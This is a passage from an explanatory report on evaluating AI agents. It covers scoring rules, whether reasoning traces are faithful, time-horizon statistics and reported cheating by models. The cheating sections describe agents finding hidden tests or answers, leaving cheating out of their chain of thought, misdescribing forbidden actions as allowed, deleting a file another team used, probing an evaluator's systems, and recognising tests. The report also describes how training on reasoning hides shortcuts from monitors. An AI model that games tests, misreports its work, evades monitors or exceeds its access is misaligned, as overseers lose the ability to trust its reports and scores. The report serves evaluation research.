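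The tools allowed should depend on the claim being tested. For a claim about finishing a job, the agent should have the tools that a person doing the job would have. For a claim about the chain of thought, the evaluator should withhold any tool that would do the steps. Running the same tasks both ways shows how much the tools contribute. The description "with tools" is too vague, because an MD5 calculation takes 196 calls with an arithmetic tool but only one with a standard hashing library.

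## Scoring answers, reading reasoning traces and handling cheating

A program can score an MD5 calculation by checking that the answer exactly matches the correct digest, because a digest with one wrong character is as useless as a random one. Evaluators can score most long tasks by several different rules, and the same attempt may pass under one rule and fail under another.

### Five scores for one attempt

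Suppose a model has to add up ten numbers and write down the running total after each one.

| Step | Number | Correct total | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | +12 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | −5 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | +9 | 23 | 23 |
| 5 | +4 | 27 | 28 |
| 6 | −6 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 | +15 | 36 | 37 |
| 8 | +3 | 39 | 40 |
| 9 | −8 | 31 | 31 |
| 10 | +11 | 42 | 42 |

The model makes two mistakes. At step 5 it adds 4 to 23 and writes 28, and at step 9 it subtracts 8 from 40 and writes 31. The mistakes happen to cancel, so the final answer is correct.

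| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| All or nothing, final answer only | Pass |
| All or nothing, every step | Fail |
| Partial credit (share of totals that are correct) | 60% |
| Step accuracy (share of steps done correctly, given the total before) | 80% |
| Position of the first error | Step 5 |

If the model had done step 9 correctly, it would have made only one mistake, and its step accuracy would have risen to 90%. But its final answer would have been 43, which is wrong, and its partial credit would have dropped to 40%.

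Scoring only the final answer takes little effort, and it suits work whose value lies in the finished result. But on a task that no model can finish, every model scores zero. Partial credit can separate such models, for example by counting the stages an agent completes or the tests its program passes. It can also overstate their ability, since an agent that completes nine easy stages but can never complete the tenth scores 90% without finishing the task. Partial scores also don't fit the formula for horizon length, which needs a rate of complete successes.

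Checking each step requires a reference for every intermediate state and a decision about how to score the steps after an error. In the example, the model did steps 6 to 8 correctly but from a wrong total, so they count as wrong for partial credit and as right for step accuracy. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis over many turns, calls such cases cascade errors. Errors specific to long interactions made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and as much as 69% of another model's, and cascade errors were the largest group among them. An evaluator who counted every cascade error as a new mistake would conclude that these agents are poor at analysing data, when many of them had made one mistake and then built on it.

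When one error is enough to fail the task, the position of the first error is the most useful measure, and its type is also informative. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), models carried out numerical procedures of up to 95 steps. When steps referred only to the previous step, 64.7% of first errors were arithmetic errors and 14.8% came from using the wrong number. Using the wrong number became more common when steps referred further back, which suggests that models have trouble retrieving earlier results.

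Chapra and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error at step 17.7 on average in their symbolic task and at step 4.3 in their social one. These averages understate how far the model usually gets, especially on the task it does well, because they leave out runs without errors and because the first error in a ten-step run can come no later than step 10.

Chapra and colleagues could find the first error automatically because a program had generated the correct steps. For ordinary reasoning, a person or another model has to read the trace. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that in mathematics, a checker that judges a whole solution at once often does well when it only has to decide whether to accept the solution. Long traces with many dependencies are harder to check, and even strong step-by-step checkers have difficulty locating the earliest error.

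### Correct answers with wrong reasoning

In a test of reasoning, a correct answer reached through wrong steps is a false positive. Chapra and colleagues found that 14.5% of the correct answers in their benchmark were false positives. Their published rates imply about 123 answers out of 850. The share varied widely by model and task.

| Model | Symbolic task | Spatial task | Social task |
|---|---|---|---|
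| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 21% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 1% | 62% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 6% | 13% |

The social task was the hardest, so its percentages come from few correct answers: 25 for Claude, 13 for Gemini and 8 for DeepSeek. Chapra and colleagues define a trial as correct only if every step is exact, but their published accuracies evidently count only final answers. Under the stricter rule, Claude's accuracy would fall from 6.2% to under 3% on the social task, but only from 71% to about 66% on the symbolic task.

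The researchers call these answers lucky guesses. That is plausible for the social task, where the model has to name the relationship between one pair of agents and there are few possible answers. They also checked 20 such answers by hand and found none that had reached the result by a different valid route. Luck is a poor explanation on the symbolic task, because the model has to give the right digit for all seven variables. On that task, a later operation can overwrite a wrong value, which removes the error. The 14.5% probably includes quite a few runs like this, which contain a real mistake but no guess.

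Other studies report larger gaps. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* reports that, for four models, between 29% and 41% of correct answers followed at least one incorrect step. When every step was right, the model's first answer was still wrong in 17% to 27% of cases. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) describes a model, rewarded in training only for the final answer, that predicted the output of programs correctly 85.6% of the time but got only 63.5% of the intermediate values right. A model also rewarded for intermediate values scored 91.6% on outputs and 80.7% on the values.

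An error in a trace doesn't always undermine the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in a correct answer. A strict check of every step would have failed all 24, but only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of those two, the model had to say which way a parameter of a violin changes when the player fits a mute. Its reasoning was wrong, but its answer was right because the mute's added mass changes the parameter in the same direction. Some of the other traces contained errors that the model later repaired. Human raters disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, since it isn't obvious whether trying out a wrong idea counts as a mistake.

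How much of this matters depends on the form of the trace. Chapra and colleagues asked for a list of exact states, where any wrong entry counts as an error. In free reasoning, a model may explore and backtrack, so an evaluator who wants to penalise bad arguments has to judge whether an error affects the conclusion.

Checking whether a reasoning trace and its answer are consistent takes less work than checking every step, but it catches only some failures. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) gives two examples. In one, the model gives the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1 and carries the mistake through later products to its answer. A consistency check would miss this because the answer follows from the trace. In the other, the model correctly works out that either of two pairs of clues is enough to determine a number, but then picks an answer option that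 contradicts this, which a consistency check would catch.

### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer

Marking the steps of a trace tests reasoning only if the steps influenced the answer. Experiments that alter a trace show that the text does affect what comes next. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) took a small model's reasoning at 90 points where it would have answered correctly and inserted a sentence announcing an earlier mistake and a wrong result. When forced to answer immediately, the model gave the inserted result 64.4% of the time and the correct one 32.2% of the time. The experiment doesn't show that the trace is complete, because a model may use everything it writes and still rely on considerations it leaves out.

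Cheating is a good test of whether reasoning traces are complete, because an evaluator can often detect it from the model's actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often cheated without mentioning it in the chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, the reasoning addressed the rules but did not prevent the cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

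Training can make reasoning traces less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

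Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning became about four times as common. Anyone monitoring this run by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

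Training on the reasoning, rather than longer training alone, probably made the model mention shortcuts less. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This is only one comparison, however.

Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when it came out because no test for it existed yet. An evaluator can reasonably treat a trace that mentions cheating as strong evidence of cheating, but a trace that doesn't mention it is much weaker evidence of honesty. That evidence is even weaker if the developer's training rewarded or penalized what the model wrote in its traces.

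### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can distort a score far more than the choice between partial and full credit. In June 2026, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its 1.1 suite of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. Sol's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

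| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts a long task ten times. Without cheating, it solves the task three times and fails three times. It passes the other four times by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. When this happens on many of the longest tasks, the choice of rule greatly changes the estimated horizon.

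METR normally counts cheating as failure. The agent was told to solve the task within certain limits and didn't, so the run doesn't show that it can. The rule also prevents cheating from improving a developer's ranking. But it can fail an agent that might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Two equally skilled models would then get different horizons because one cheats more, so the horizon measures both ability and behaviour.

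The case for discarding cheating runs is that they don't show what the agent could have done honestly, so an evaluator should treat them as missing data. That would work well if cheating were equally common on tasks the agent could and couldn't solve. If agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, discarding removes mostly runs that would have failed, and the estimated horizon is too long. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

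Counting cheating as success has the weakest justification, at least for a measure of software work, because the agent is exploiting a feature of the test. A customer who asks for a working program has no answer key for the agent to find. Counting cheating as success also gives a result far above the suite's reliable limit of 16 hours. The number might still interest somebody who wants to know what a model could do with no regard for rules, since the agent did reach the goal as the scoring program defined it, and finding a way around an obstacle can take skill.

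METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the standard rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older.

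The choice of rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 23, while the upper end of the interval under the standard rule is 8 times the lower end. A horizon for a model that cheats often is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many runs involved cheating, on which tasks, and what the horizon would be under the other rules.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the safety start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so they don't end up in training data.

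| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places and that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

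According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the 25 scenarios are spread over 11 environments and each variant runs five times. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between Astra and the two Claude models, but not for the difference between any of these and Grok 4.7.

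Gray Swan also uses a broad definition, which covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is harmful, but it wouldn't inflate a test score the way finding a hidden answer does. A 4% rate here would therefore measure different behaviour from a 4% rate in METR's tests.

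Cheating rates were much closer together among the models in AISI's tests of cybersecurity skills. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%), Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The three OpenAI models are too close to rank, so Sol didn't stand out as it did in METR's tests. METR notes that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks that training methods have a large effect.

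Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how the wording of instructions affects cheating, using 22 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks and three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating raised some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. Asking models to solve the tasks legitimately didn't stop the cheating. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The cheating also shifted from looking up solutions online towards searching the test's own systems for the answer.

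Four models cheated more under stricter instructions. This may be chance, because the study's 1,518 runs work out to 23 attempts per model under each set of instructions, one for each task.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST, the US standards agency, which detected cheating in 0.3% of runs on a well-known set of cybersecurity tasks. In the new study, about 15% of the runs with ordinary instructions passed by cheating. Part of the gap may be due to detection. NIST reused data from earlier evaluations and says its figures include only what its current tool detected, so some cases may have been missed.

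### Flagging and reviewing runs

Evaluators can't read every transcript of a large test, so they usually have a language model read them first. AISI's monitor goes through all the reasoning and actions in a run and labels both individual actions and the whole run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it misses by running it on cases people had found. For its published capability scores, AISI also has people review the transcripts. NIST had a person confirm each case of successful cheating it reported.

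Human review of flagged runs corrects false accusations but doesn't find the cheating that the monitor missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the monitor flags 90 of them along with 5% of the honest runs. Reviewers then read 135 transcripts and clear the 45 honest ones. The other ten cases of cheating remain among the 865 unread runs. Reading a random sample of 100 of these would help estimate how many were missed, but the sample would have about a 30% chance of containing none of the ten. AISI accordingly describes its rates as lower bounds.

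A missed case of cheating matters most on a long task that few models can solve, because one false success there can noticeably change a model's time horizon. It makes sense for reviewers to read every success on these tasks, whether or not it was flagged.

Asking the model whether it cheated is an unreliable substitute for review. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Many said the action was allowed, which may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Ambiguous rules also make review harder, because reviewers have to decide whether an unusual solution was forbidden or merely unexpected.

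Flagged runs can also reveal faults in the test. AISI had misconfigured one task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept looking for other ways to get the answer, and eventually tried to reach AISI's systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. An evaluator who saw only the final score would have recorded an ordinary failure.

### Awareness of being tested

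A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real work. It might cheat less because it expects someone to check, or more because it treats the task as a puzzle with no consequences. The warnings in Kouremetis's experiment could have reduced cheating in this way, since a list of forbidden behaviour is a sign of a test. If so, 8.5% is a poor estimate of how often the same models would cheat unobserved.

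Evaluators mostly look for such awareness in traces, which can leave it out. METR saw substantial awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another group with early access, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 had. The simplest interpretation is that Sol recognises tests less often, but OpenAI's own documentation warns that it may recognise them without writing this down. Counting mentions can't show which explanation is right, and Google's training run showed that a model can stop mentioning something without behaving any better.

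METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, since such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions. If later models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more concerned, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out, it adds, requires deep access to the developer's systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

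Tests built from real work avoid part of the problem. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model and has the new model respond instead. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. That rate is far below the 12.6% in AISI's tests, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of test awareness, because everyday coding also gives an agent fewer reasons to break rules than a hard security challenge does. To measure that effect, an evaluator would have to give a model the same tasks with and without signs that they are a test, and identify cheating from its actions instead of its reasoning.

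## Estimating a time horizon and its uncertainty

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its passes and failures on 228 tasks. The result depends on the shape of the curve, the number of long tasks and the accuracy of the human completion times. Several reanalyses in 2026 measured how much each factor affects the result.

### The logistic curve

METR's curve has two parameters. One is the 50% time horizon, h. The other, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person time t, the model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are

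odds = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by 2^β. The success rate follows a falling, S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of human time.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so

(240 / 40)^β = 4

β = ln(4) / ln(6) ≈ 0.77

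A 16-hour task is four times as long as the 50% horizon, so the odds of success are (1/4)^0.77, or about 0.34. The chance of success is then 0.34 / 1.34, or about 25%. By the same formula, the model would complete about one in seven 40-hour tasks.

According to its March 2026 research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR fits the curve separately for each model, choosing the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and a task counts for less if its family is large, so that twenty variants of one task don't carry the weight of twenty unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, METR randomly samples families, tasks and attempts, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve to each sample. The interval therefore shows how much the horizon might change with a different set of tasks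 of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or for a badly chosen curve.

### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve, in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time. This is the formula for constant step accuracy with minutes in place of steps. It gives each agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

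chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

The curve has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon, for example, is always ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours, the two curves predict quite different success rates at other task lengths.

| Human time | Logistic curve (β = 0.77) | Half-life curve |
|---|---|---|
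| 10 minutes | 92% | 97% |
| 40 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 6% |
| 40 hours | 14% | 0.1% |

Measured ratios between the two horizons give a rough test of the half-life model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's first figures for GPT-5 and o3. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 below follows from percentages in METR's March note.

| Model | Tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
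|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | METR | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | METR | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR | 12 hours | About 70 minutes | 10% |
| GPT-5 | Project Euler | 34 minutes | 14 minutes | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Project Euler | 3.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | Project Euler | 4.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 32% |

The Project Euler rows come from *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026). Project Euler is a website with problems that require both mathematics and programming. The study covers 3,840 attempts at 50 of them by 26 model configurations. A configuration is a model at a given effort setting, sometimes inside a more elaborate scaffold. The human time for each problem is the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times, counted from when the site published the problem.

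Holmes and Schmitt tested the half-life curve by sorting the problems into six groups by human time and comparing the curve with the success rate in each group. The median R² across 22 configurations was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. It was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. The half-lives were close to the 50% horizons from the logistic curve, for example 4.1 and 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4.

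This support is weaker than it sounds. Many different curves pass close to six steadily falling points, and the researchers had to drop any group in which a model solved nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the strongest models' 50% horizons, so the data hardly cover the lengths at which the two curves differ most. Holmes and Schmitt add that the reasoning behind the half-life model doesn't suit Project Euler very well. Solving a problem there usually depends on finding a single mathematical shortcut, after which there is little work left to get wrong.

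On METR's tasks, the ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are well below the 32% that the half-life model predicts. The risk within each task could still be constant, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens the combined curve. If half the tasks in a suite had a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours, the suite would have a 50% horizon of about three hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes, a ratio of 22%. METR's suite ranges from cybersecurity to machine-learning research, whereas Project Euler problems are much more alike. This may be why the same two models have such different ratios on the two sets.

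### How the choice of curve changes the horizon

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting software mistakenly applied regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest task lengths, and a flatter curve crosses at a longer length. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons, most of all for older models.

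Even with the corrected curve, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of short tasks and the model gets 90%, a flatter curve improves the overall fit, even though it fits other tasks less well. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

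An 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. Because a single β has to describe both ends of the curve, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on tasks it rarely solves, as METR points out in a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons.

METR compared the logistic curve with about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and moving averages that assume no formula. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR tested each method's predictions by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The best method gave all models the same slope, β, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. With this method, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is a little over 8 hours,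 which is within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Analyses disagree about whether the published 80% horizons are too short or too long. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long. Because the analyses differ so much, an 80% horizon deserves less weight than a 50% one, even though it sounds more cautious.

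### When more human time doesn't mean more difficulty

All of METR's curves assume that the difficulty of tasks for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it, and used a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty.

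The conversion was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. A model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 has therefore improved much less than the almost two doublings on the usual chart suggest.

The new method predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version did, on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of these models' new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis has little effect on recent estimates.

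Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't directly involve human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own improved method did. METR's trend line seems to track growing ability well, but for models in the flat region, the minutes on its axis shouldn't be taken literally.

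The flat region is also a reason for caution about longer tasks. METR's suite stops at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond that. If 40-hour tasks are barely harder for models than 20-hour ones, measured horizons will rise sharply without much improvement in the models. A straight-line fit would not reveal this, and Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the conversion curve alongside any new horizons.

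### Errors in the human times

The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates in its March note that 80% of individual human attempts take a time within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For lengths estimated by a researcher or expert, the factor is about four.

Random errors of this size in the estimated task lengths inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The tasks with the longest estimates include many whose estimates happened to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%. For the other correction, METR added more random error to the task times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR can't rule out a true effect anywhere from zero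 to 60%.

Correcting for people's failed attempts raises the estimated time horizon. For a model like Opus 4.6, the increase of 28 to 47% that ErnestScribbler estimated in November 2026 could cancel much of the reduction from random error. In its note, METR leaves this correction for later work.

ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which widened the models' confidence intervals by a modest 14%. A systematic error is more serious. ErnestScribbler calculates a 2.3-fold shift for such an error, so if the reported horizon is 12 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

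Doubling times are much more stable, and moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If METR has overestimated only the long tasks, by a factor of two, the true rise is from 1 hour to 8, which is three doublings at more than five months each. One such error would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

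Even a well-measured doubling time doesn't determine how time horizons will grow. Moss fitted four growth curves to the 1.1 results and found that they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

The choice of human baseline can greatly change a time horizon when nobody controls the timing. On Project Euler, GPT-5.4 has a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours when the baseline is the single fastest solver and 107 hours when it is the 50 fastest, largely because many of those people probably didn't start on the day the problem appeared. METR times people under supervision, so its errors should be far smaller.

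### Too few long tasks

In December 2025 the most widely read criticism of METR's chart concerned sample size. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) reports that the leading models' horizons during 2025 were between one and four hours, and that only 14 tasks in the suite were that long. The topics of these tasks, mostly cybersecurity and machine learning, were listed in a published paper. A developer could therefore raise its models' measured horizons by training on similar material. This could happen unintentionally, because developers have other reasons to work on those skills.

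A few tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

Fourteen tasks is a very small sample. If a model solves 7 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 23% to 77%. On the logistic curve from the 4-hour example, a 23% success rate corresponds to 19-hour tasks and a 77% rate to 50-minute tasks. The results on shorter and longer tasks narrow this range, but only if the curve has the right shape.

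In reply to the post, one reader pointed out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, already shows how little the data can establish about a single model. Others argued that the long-term trend doesn't depend on the 14 tasks, because it is supported by six years of models and by similar trends in other sets of tasks. This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't justify using the chart to compare models released a few months apart, as many people did.

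shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve makes exponential growth appear almost automatically. A METR employee, speaking personally, answered that many other curves give the same trend. The March note supports the employee, at least in that the alternatives changed individual horizons by much less than the growth over the period.

A related complaint was that a horizon adds little to plain accuracy, because shash42 could reproduce the trend from each model's overall score. One reply accepted this observation and explained that if task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a model that passes 70% of the tasks will have a horizon about 70% of the way along the scale. Within one suite, a horizon is therefore mostly accuracy in a different unit. The unit is still useful, because readers learn more from "about two hours" than from "58% of METR's tasks".

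The post also claimed that human time stops predicting success once the very short tasks are excluded. A reader who reran the analysis without them found almost the same slope, but R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Human time evidently still predicts success on the longer tasks, but much less well than the headline figure suggests.

METR later checked whether the 34 tasks in its suite with public instructions and solutions were inflating its results. Removing them changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks, which count as eight hours each. On one of these, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, while Opus 4.5 had never succeeded.

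Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model is also unusually good at this kind of optimisation work. METR concludes that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. But the check can't address shash42's point about topics, because training on similar problems would help with the private tasks too.

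Only new tasks would add much information, because a second attempt at the same task mostly repeats the first one's result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happens 83% of the time.

Using only the best tasks also has a drawback, because it leaves less data. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who appears to have worked on the original paper objects to an analysis that kept only higher-quality tasks and only the two years since GPT-4. Cutting the period to a third triples the uncertainty in the growth rate. Using fewer tasks as well makes it 6.9 times as large, so the cleaner data could hardly support any conclusion about growth.

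### Inferring human time from models' results

Because timing people is expensive, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to use models' results to estimate how long tasks take people. Their method borrows from the statistics of school exams, which can estimate both a question's difficulty and a student's ability from which students got which questions right.

BRIDGE places task difficulty and model ability on a common scale, so that a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each task also has a parameter for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The scale has no natural unit, so BRIDGE relates it to human time using METR's original 170 tasks, for which human times exist. On these tasks, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26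 times as much human time. A task two units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about 5 hours.

BRIDGE checks its conversion to human time on tasks with independent information about how long people take. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the fastest recorded human solution. For SWE-bench Verified, where engineers had sorted software problems into four broad categories by how long they take, the estimates rose with each longer category. On both benchmarks, BRIDGE's estimates were better than those Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. By this method, the leading models' 50% horizon doubles about every six months, close to the seven months in METR's original paper.

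BRIDGE gets its conversion from METR's data, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. BRIDGE also assumes that tasks that are hard for models take people a long time. If an office task takes a person two minutes but models fail it because they misread the screen, BRIDGE would estimate that it takes a person hours.

The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found also makes it hard to convert difficulty back to minutes. If tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, any such conversion is close to a guess. BRIDGE is least helpful for very long tasks, where METR needs it most, because it can't give a reliable difficulty to a task that no model has solved. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench check.

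### Why 99% reliability is hard to measure

A company that wants to hand over work to a model without checking the results cares about tasks the model almost never fails. The 50% horizon gives little information about these tasks. For the model with a 4-hour horizon, extrapolating from the same 50% point gives a 99% horizon of 38 seconds with the logistic curve and three and a half minutes with the half-life curve.

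Measuring a 99% horizon directly takes hundreds of tasks of similar length. A model would have to pass about 300 different tasks without failing any before an evaluator could be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 99%. With one failure, the number of tasks needed rises to about 470. METR's suite has 228 tasks of all lengths, and repeated attempts at the same task are a poor substitute for new tasks.

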